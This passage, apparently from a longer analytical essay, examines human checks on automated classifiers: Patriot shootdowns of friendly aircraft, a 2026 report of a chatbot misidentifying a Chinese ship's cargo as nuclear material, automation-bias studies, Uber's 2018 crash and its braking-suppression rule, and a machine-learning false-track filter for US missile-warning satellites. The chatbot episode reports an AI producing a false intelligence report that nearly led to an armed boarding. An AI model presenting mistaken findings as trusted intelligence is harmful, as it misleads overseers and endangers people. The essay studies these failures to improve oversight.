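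The identification query was the crew's main protection against a wrong classification. A ground unit sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado's equipment did not answer. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, which could have occurred without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew also had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup mode. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly during the war and poorly in many exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

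Missiles never reply, but the lack of a reply did not prove that a track was a missile, because friendly aircraft with broken equipment don't reply either. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 failed to reply. That would have produced about 2,050 friendly flights that didn't reply, compared with nine missiles. Most flights never came near any one battery, so no crew faced those totals, but a track that didn't reply was still much more likely to be a friendly aircraft with a fault than a missile.

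The crew also knew too little about the airspace around them. Their battery's voice and data equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they communicated with headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a reply.

The crew were fully trained, but the board reported that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But to the crew, waiting meant risking their own lives if the symbol was correct.

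Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire immediately. The system then showed a false track, this time of a ballistic missile, apparently because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was still in automatic firing mode, so in Scharre's account it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot.

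There is a serious argument for that automatic mode, since a crew that paused to question every classification might have let a missile through. Patriot engaged all nine of the missiles, and the task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft. The task force said that the largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this campaign had thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

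### A Chinese ship, 2026

In the Patriot cases, the machine classified radar data. A language model that analysed text produced a report that alarmed the US military in spring 2026, during its war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

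An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to the news agency Report (2026), which relays CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. NORAD's faulty messages in 1980 also came in a trusted format.

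Four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and established that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It remains unclear what prompted them to look, or what evidence showed that the identification was false. Those details would help determine whether the military's checks worked or someone happened to question the report in time.

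The analyst was also a person in the loop, and had the best opportunity to check the chatbot's answer against the intelligence behind it. Both the analyst and whoever approved the preparations missed the error before someone caught it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites officials familiar with the systems as saying that the government has no single standard for checking AI output.

The Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii, where the manifest information originated, did not respond to CNN. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports that an unnamed defence official later spoke to the Spanish news agency Europa Press. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story, declining to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, but said the department remained committed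 to rigorously verifying all intelligence.

All the public details come from CNN's anonymous sources. Other outlets have repeated the story widely but have not independently confirmed it, just as Oko's four later launch reports did not independently confirm its first. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed through, or whether the analyst knew of the error when it went out.

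The retellings also disagree about how the chatbot got its material. In most of them it drew on the government's secret holdings itself, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both kinds of material. The difference is important because an analyst who supplied the material already had the evidence needed to check the answer, whereas one who left the searching to the chatbot may never have seen the passages it relied on.

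One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Sources also suggested why such errors get through. Some officials complained of pressure to publish faster. In Știrile ProTV's version, *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources thought that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without enough questioning. These are impressions, but experimenters have measured something similar.

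### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and all the students knew that the gauges were reliable. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, users followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

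Patriot's crews acted on a wrong recommendation. The drop from 97 to 59 per cent is more worrying for a filter that dismisses warnings. If the filter dismisses the warning of a real launch, the operator gets no prompt, and an operator who has learned to wait for prompts is less likely to notice the launch in other data.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to a military task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of the images without its marking and decide whether to fire on it. After they had answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases in one experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in another (423 people). Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to 50, which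 is chance level. But they had only a brief memory of the image to check the advice against, so it made some sense to defer to a machine they thought competent. A trained operator with the data still on screen should do better.

Specialists do better, but sometimes only slightly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI's, and the researchers had made some of these ratings wrong. The table shows the share of images they rated correctly.

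| Radiologists | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how much protection a human check can lose. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A very experienced reader who was wrong 18 per cent of the time, whatever the machine's answer, would leave about two uncorrected. At the rate in the table, the same reader would leave five or six, and an inexperienced one would leave eight. The 18 per cent comes from images where the AI was helping, so a reader working without it would probably leave more than two. Even so, once the reader has seen the machine's answer, the reader's errors are no longer independent of the machine's.

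In a 2025 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

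The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most relevant to the ship report because it tested text from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases. One group received correct advice throughout and scored 84.9 per cent. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3 per cent. Training in the weaknesses of AI had not been enough to protect the physicians from these errors, although a trial this small gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

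In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a crew more likely to trust a system too much.

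None of these experiments used real warning crews, and students or doctors may defer to a machine more or less than officers who know their sensors. People can also err by not believing a machine when it is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

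### What makes a review a real check

A reviewer needs time mainly so that new evidence can arrive. If the Patriot crew had waited, they would have seen the Tornado's path change. The officials who examined the ship report had longer than a minute and could go back to the intelligence behind it. Reviewers of a launch warning are more like the Patriot crew, because they must state their confidence before any radar data arrive. They would learn little from spending extra seconds on the same satellite track.

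They also need the raw data, as officers had in November 1979, and not only a symbol or a finished report. Raw data are not always enough, since the radiologists had the complete image and many still followed the wrong rating. The data help people who can interpret them without the machine, and a crew that usually reads the machine's output will gradually lose that skill. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews need much deeper expertise to supervise such a system.

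A separate source of evidence can expose an error that isn't visible in the data, if it reaches the reviewer. In February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Whether or not software proposed the school as a target, the people choosing targets could not see the analyst's correction. The Patriot crew likewise lacked the airspace picture that others had.

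It would help if reviewers saw this separate evidence and recorded their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. In Holbrook's experiments, people gave way to the machine even after recording a judgement, so this doesn't guarantee that reviewers will stick to their view. But it leaves a record of the disagreement, which a commander could treat as a reason to hold.

Reviewers must also have the authority to disagree, in practice as well as on paper. The Patriot crew were free to hold fire, but everything in their training pushed them to shoot. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had even less freedom in June 1980, because his orders did not let him act on his own doubts. Petrov had the authority to call an alarm false, and he used it. A legal promise that a human will make the decision guarantees this authority at most. The people who design the system still determine how much time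 and what evidence the reviewer has.

Checking a machine's dismissals is harder than checking its alarms, because real launches are rare among the dismissals. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports counter this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the scans, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A warning centre could likewise mix recorded missile tracks into a filter's discards, but it would have to use a separate system to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

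## A learned system that delayed its own response: the Uber test car in 2018

There is usually no public record when a machine holds back an alarm, but there is one for the experimental self-driving car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in that time.

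The NTSB says developing such systems relies on machine learning, but it does not explain how this car's classifier worked internally. The rules that acted on the classifier's output were simpler, with fixed braking limits and a timer.

### The last six seconds

The software combined data from radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted where the object would go. It based the prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal assigned to its class. The goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

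Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions. Calculating speed and direction requires at least two positions, so a newly reclassified object had no known direction of travel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software kept changing her class.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
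| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
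| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the wait ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

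The radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her. But when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. When combining sensor data, the software ranked some sensors above others and gave more weight to recent observations, and it apparently lost the radar's speed estimate when the lidar took over.

The software might still have failed to predict the pedestrian's path if it had kept her earlier positions. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, whenever her label stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, it still predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. By the time it detected an emergency, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between first detecting her and the impact had passed.

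### A one-second wait

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression".

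Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the document does not link any of these to false braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the car's response might be reasonable from a technical perspective.

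The one-second delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over. This could work only if the operator was watching the road and recognised the hazard without help, because no alert sounded when the suppression began. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. But even an attentive operator would have had no sign that the software had detected an emergency and was delaying braking.

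Early accounts of this part of the sequence were slightly wrong. Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the operator. The final report gives 1.2 seconds and records an alert, though only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The software's next step had a flaw that its designers could have found by working through its rules. After the one-second delay, it checked whether braking within its limits would prevent the collision. It braked if so, and otherwise sounded the alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. But the software had classified the situation as an emergency because braking within those limits would not prevent the collision. By the end of the delay the car was almost 19 metres closer, so braking within the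 limits was even less likely to be enough, unless the obstacle had moved away or had never existed. For a real obstacle that stayed in the road, the rules therefore led almost inevitably to a late alert and a gentle slowdown.

The one-second delay probably made less difference in Tempe than the changing labels did. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at the full 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at less than 20 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have taken more than a second to reach full force. Even without the delay, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. To reduce that speed much further, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake more sharply.

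### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting brake commands. According to Fortune's report of the preliminary findings, Uber also said that switching the systems off was meant to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour.

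Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the factory system on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The simulated car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about the system's top speed for detecting pedestrians, 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

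The simulation also undermines Uber's distinction between preventing a collision and softening one. In the 17 versions without a collision, the braking gave Herzberg time to walk clear of the car's path. A car can therefore avoid a pedestrian even when it cannot stop before reaching her. A rule that allows hard braking only when braking is certain to prevent the crash will rule it out in some of these cases.

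The factory system was a safeguard independent of Uber's classifier and suppression rule. Uber had also removed another safeguard, the second person in its test cars, whom it phased out from autumn 2017 according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. If a designer expects another safeguard to catch a rule's errors, removing that safeguard makes the rule more dangerous even if its code stays the same.

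### The findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the test route, and that the agency should not have treated Uber's part as merely contributory. His objection is persuasive with regard to design, because a more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, but the suppression rule would have remained in every car in the fleet. The NTSB did address the design separately, finding that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

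Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to soften an impact and increase its braking force four times as fast. Uber's internal audit had called for an independent automatic braking system, and Uber now left Volvo's system on. Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so the technical obstacles to running both systems had been solvable.

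Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its new software and reported that the software would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking with more than four seconds left. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle. Uber also told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased since it removed the suppression. But it had also lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and changed much else, so the false alarms that had led it to add the suppression might have returned at higher speeds.

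The NTSB also recommended that Uber's unit finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed this recommendation in April 2024 and that another developer has acquired the unit since the crash.

### Analysing the rule as a hazard

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways that part of a system could cause harm, even when it works as designed. Action suppression needed its own hazard analysis because it worked as designed in Tempe and still contributed to the danger. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed this risk.

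A rule that delays or dismisses alarms applies to false alarms and to real obstacles that the software has noticed late or misunderstood. If the software tracks an obstacle well, it slows or steers early and the rule never comes into play. Suppose a car meets 10,000 real obstacles and handles 9,990 of them smoothly. The software notices the other ten late or misunderstands them, and they trigger the rule, as do 90 false alarms. The software has mishandled only one obstacle in 1,000, but one in ten of the alarms that the rule holds back is real.

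These real cases may also look like false alarms. In Tempe, the system kept changing its classification of a person walking with a bicycle, who did not fit neatly into any one class. A designer could easily treat an object that appears suddenly and keeps changing class as noise, and have the system wait. Developers therefore need to test a suppression rule on difficult real cases as well as on many false alarms. They also need to ask what happens during the delay if the alarm is real, whether anyone else knows about it, and what the system does when the delay ends.

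The same questions apply to a learned filter for missile warnings. If the filter's label for a track switches between missile, aircraft and clutter, the filter should keep the track's earlier positions through each change. The crew should be able to see when the filter is holding a track back. Its designers also have to decide in advance whether an unresolved track goes to the crew or disappears when the hold ends, and check that decision against a real launch that the filter cannot classify reliably.

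### Limits of the comparison with launch warning

A car that brakes for a shadow can release the brakes a moment later, usually causing only a jolt, or at worst a collision from behind. Uber could therefore remove the suppression and let the car brake on less certain evidence. Retaliation for a nuclear attack does great harm and cannot be reversed, so the crash in Tempe gives no reason to shorten the checks before a missile launch. Showing a doubtful track to a warning crew is closer to braking, because an officer can easily reverse it by cancelling the report. However, showing crews doubtful tracks hundreds of times a day would still have drawbacks.

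The two fields also differ in how much evidence developers can collect. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and after the crash its engineers had a recording of the case their software had failed to handle. Designers of a missile-warning filter have no recording of a nuclear attack. The Tempe crash is a single accident, so it shows how a suppression rule can fail but not how often, and the NTSB does not say how many needless emergency manoeuvres the rule prevented.

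Waiting can also be more useful in launch warning than it was in Tempe. Uber's one-second delay allowed time only for more readings from the same sensors, after the system had already misclassified Herzberg, and for intervention by an operator who had received no alert. A warning centre that holds a satellite report may be able to check it against data from a separate radar.

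## The machine-learning filter for US missile-warning satellites

The clearest public example of a learned filter in launch warning is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the US defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the SBIRS satellites. It works early in the warning process, when software selects which tracks to show a crew, before any radar could check them. The Space Force has published the filter's intended benefits, but not how often it rejects a real launch.

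### What Northrop built

The project won an internal competition in 2022 at Space Systems Command, the branch of the Space Force that buys its equipment. The prize was $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes, with about 1,200 false alarms for each real event.

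The filter analyses dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time. The Space Force planned to add it without disturbing the system's existing algorithms. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* describes the training data as archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that developers have to add other countries' new and modified weapons to the training. He also expected the problem of false tracks to grow, because more sensitive satellites produce more of them.

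In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the algorithms removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events. Reim also gives 80 per cent for Northrop's algorithms, but the company's web page gives 70. Nobody has published the study, so both figures are the developers' claims. The figures may describe different versions of the software, or the same version with different score limits for rejecting a track.

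It is also unclear what happens to a rejected track. Stengel said the system would still show an operator a track that did not look like a real missile, and the operator would decide. But Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events presented to operators, and Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, likens the idea to a spam filter. If operators still saw every track in the usual way, the number presented to them could not fall by 80 per cent.

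There are at least two ways to reconcile these statements. The filter might remove the tracks it scores as clearly false and mark only the doubtful ones for an operator. Or it might keep every track but move the unlikely ones out of the main view, as an email program moves suspected spam to a separate folder. Only the second design would let an operator still find a real launch that the filter had misjudged.

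### Whether the filter is in service

The Space Force planned operational acceptance of the filter, the step at which a unit formally takes a system into use, for the first three months of 2025. There appears to be no public confirmation that this happened, nor any announcement of a delay or cancellation. In April 2025, Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of an SBIRS ground system, but this was a transportable station that replaced an older mobile one, not the filter.

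A larger change to the ground software came later that year. The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the Space Force's new ground system for processing data from its infrared warning satellites, and it is meant to support both SBIRS and its successors. Space Operations Command reports that on 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's second delivery, which included new software for processing missile data.

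FORGE probably uses machine learning, but only its developer says so. SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the processing software, claims "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says this helps crews detect more and fainter threats earlier. Space Systems Command credits SciTec with the processing software in its account of the delivery but does not mention machine learning. None of these accounts mentions Northrop's filter. Space Operations Command says that FORGE will take in capabilities from outside the programme, so the filter could be running in FORGE, in the older SBIRS software, or not at all.

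SciTec's claim concerns a different task from Northrop's. A learned detector that makes the system more sensitive will usually also find more clutter, as Stengel warned, and a filter then has to remove it. Suppose greater sensitivity doubled the false alarms for each real launch from 1,200 to 2,400. A filter that removed 80 per cent of them would leave 480, compared with 240 without the added sensitivity. The crew would still be better off than with no filter, and the extra false alarms may be worth accepting to detect fainter missiles.

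New satellites create another difficulty for a filter that learned from SBIRS archives. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that FORGE has also processed data from a wide-field-of-view satellite launched in 2022. Sensors differ in resolution, noise and viewing angle, so the same rocket can produce different tracks. Developers would need to retest the filter on each new sensor, and at first they would have few real launches for this.

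### How a classifier tells a rocket from a glint

From geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, a rocket's exhaust plume is too small to show an outline. *Research on infrared point target recognition method based on space-based early warning* (Ouyang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats a launch as a point target, a single spot of light. A classifier therefore cannot recognise a rocket by its outline, as it would a cat in a photograph. Stengel included shape among the filter's features but did not explain what he meant. He may have been referring to the shape of the path or of the rise and fall in brightness.

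The classifier can still use the spot's brightness, its movement and, if the sensor records more than one infrared band, its relative strength in each. The table gives typical patterns.

| Source | Brightness over time | Movement | Infrared bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket plume | Rises quickly and lasts for a minute or more; may dip when a stage separates | Accelerates along a smooth path | Strong where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide radiate |
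| Sun glint | Changes with the angle between Sun, cloud and satellite | Drifts slowly | Resembles sunlight, so stronger at short wavelengths |
| Fire | Flickers, often for hours | Stays in place or spreads slowly | Cooler than a plume, so stronger at long wavelengths |
| Sensor noise | Usually lasts for one or two images | Follows no steady path | Shows no consistent pattern |

None of these features is enough alone, because an explosion brightens as fast as a rocket and an aircraft using its afterburner moves along a smooth path. A classifier gains most of its power by combining features. Suppose the odds that a track is real start at 1 to 1,200, and that steady acceleration is 40 times as common among real tracks as among false ones. A track with steady acceleration then has odds of 1 to 30. If its brightness pattern is also 40 times as common among real tracks, the odds rise to 4 to 3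 in favour of a launch.

That calculation assumes that the two features provide separate evidence, but they often overlap, since a missile that burns for longer also has more time to accelerate. Multiplying the odds anyway would count some of the evidence twice and make the system overconfident. A learned classifier can avoid much of this error because it learns from examples how often features occur together.

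Engineers have long used hand-written rules to sort tracks by similar features. *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Target Surveillance With Radar Sensors* (2021) describes radar systems that detect false tracks by their lifetime, proximity and dynamics, and identifies only two papers that used AI for this step. A hand-written rule might reject every track that lasts less than 30 seconds, but a learned classifier could keep a short track that is already moving fast and brightening, as a missile might be when it emerges from cloud.

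Both kinds of filter have little data at first. Estimating acceleration takes at least three images, because two positions give only a speed. At one image every ten seconds, three images span 20 seconds. A missile that starts from rest and gains 10 metres per second every second has travelled two kilometres by then, mostly upwards. From nearly overhead, it appears to have hardly moved, so it looks much like a fire. A single satellite also measures only the direction of the light, so to calculate altitude, the software needs a second satellite's view or an assumption about how missiles fly.

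The filter should therefore keep updating a young track's score as new images arrive, rather than make one final decision. It can also require much stronger evidence to reject a track in the first minute than later. McCorvey, the official who led the winning team, wanted data processed "in the blink of an eye". That is a reasonable goal for computing time, but faster computing cannot shorten the wait for the rocket to move.

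### What simulated launches can leave out

Real examples of missile launches are scarce and mostly secret, so researchers outside the military often train and test on simulations. Ouyang and colleagues tested their method, which distinguishes rocket exhausts at different temperatures, on images generated by commercial software that models a satellite's infrared sensor. They report that it worked, which shows that the temperatures left distinguishable patterns in the simulated images. A real sensor might not record the same patterns through real cloud.

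A simulation contains only the effects its developers thought to include. If Oko's engineers had trained a classifier on simulated data, their simulation would probably have left out the alignment of Sun, cloud and satellite that caused the 1983 alarm. Testing the classifier on more images from that simulation would not have revealed the omission, because the test images would have lacked the alignment too.

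A classifier can also learn to distinguish simulated data from real data rather than missiles from false alarms. If developers add simulated rockets to an archive of real false alarms, and the simulated tracks have slightly smoother noise, the model can separate the two groups almost perfectly by measuring smoothness. It would score very well in testing and then reject a real missile, whose noise is as rough as that of the real false alarms. Developers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated plumes into real recorded backgrounds and using only real launches for the final test.

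Northrop had the considerable advantage of real tracks of both kinds. But for a weapon that another country has tested only once or twice, the company would have to rely on those few recordings or create artificial ones, and for a weapon that nobody has seen in flight, its developers can only guess at the track. Stengel spoke of adding new weapons to the "training scenarios" but did not say how his developers obtain the examples.

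Real data can also be mislabelled or incomplete. A person or earlier software labelled each archived track as real or false. If a crew once dismissed a real launch by mistake and nobody corrected the record, the archive lists it as a false alarm. A model that learned to dismiss similar launches would then score a correct rejection in testing. The archive also leaves out any launch that earlier software discarded before forming a track. The claim that the filter lost no real events therefore means, at most, that it kept every track the archive labelled as real.

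### The missing miss rate

If the filter removes 80 per cent of the false tracks and loses no launches, about one in 241 tracks reaching the crew would be real, compared with one in 1,201 before. At the published monthly rate, the crew would have to examine about 43 tracks a day instead of 217. With the 70 per cent cut given on Northrop's web page, they would have to examine about 65 a day, and one in 361 would be real.

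These reductions are useful, but they don't show whether the filter is safe, because deleting 80 per cent of all tracks at random would achieve the same cut and also discard about 80 per cent of the missile tracks.

The filter's acceptable miss rate depends partly on how many launches the crew misses without it. The best argument for such a filter is that it could reduce total misses even if it sometimes rejects a real launch. Suppose a crew overlooks 2 per cent of real launches when it must sort through 1,200 false tracks for each one, but only 1 per cent when there are 240. The filter would then help as long as it rejected less than about 1 per cent of real launches.

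Nobody has published the figures needed to test that argument, and there is some reason to doubt that the crew's own performance would improve so much. Even after filtering, launches would be rarer than the targets that people often missed in the visual-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Warning crews have better training and clearer signals than those participants, so their miss rate is probably far lower, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to do much better when the frequency of launches rises from one in 1,201 to one in 241.

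Developers can estimate the filter's miss rate only by testing it on real launches. Suppose it handles n launches without a miss. If its true miss rate is m, and the launches are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − m)^n

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below m, testers need enough launches to make a clean run unlikely if the rate were really that high. They therefore need

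(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, m is 0.001, and the answer is 2,995 launches. Dividing three by the miss rate gives a close approximation, 3,000. If the filter missed one launch, the testers would need about 4,700 launches in total to support the same claim.

The proof-of-concept study used more than 100,000 tracks and reportedly lost no real events. The limit this places on the miss rate depends on how many of the tracks were real, which no public source gives. If the study kept the usual ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real track, it contained about 83 real tracks, and missing none of them shows only that the miss rate is below about 3.5 per cent, or one launch in 28. If the developers instead made half the tracks real, the same result would put the miss rate below 1 in 16,000.

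The calculation also assumes that the developers tested the filter on tracks they had not used to train it. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples and then classify them without error. Neither Space Force article says whether the developers kept a separate test set. Real launches are scarce, so the developers would have been tempted to use all of them for training.

The published figures of 6,500 events a month and 1,200 false alarms for each real event imply only about five real events a month, so collecting 3,000 new launches would take 46 years. At the rate implied by the SBIRS commander's estimate of about 1,000 missiles in 2020, it would take three years. The two figures must be based on different counts. A single "event" may contain many missiles, for example, or the 6,500 may exclude some of the launches that crews track. Anyone evaluating the filter would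 need to resolve this discrepancy first, because it changes the testing time more than tenfold.

Updates make it harder to know how often the filter misses a launch. Retraining it on a new weapon changes its parameters, and the new version may reject a launch that the old one accepted. Developers can replay old launches through it in minutes, which is well worth doing, but the replay is a weaker test than before if some of those launches are now in the training data. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements to FORGE continuously. That is mostly an advantage for hand-written code, but with a learned filter, developers have to estimate the miss rate again after every change to the model.

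### Why tests do not represent a wartime salvo

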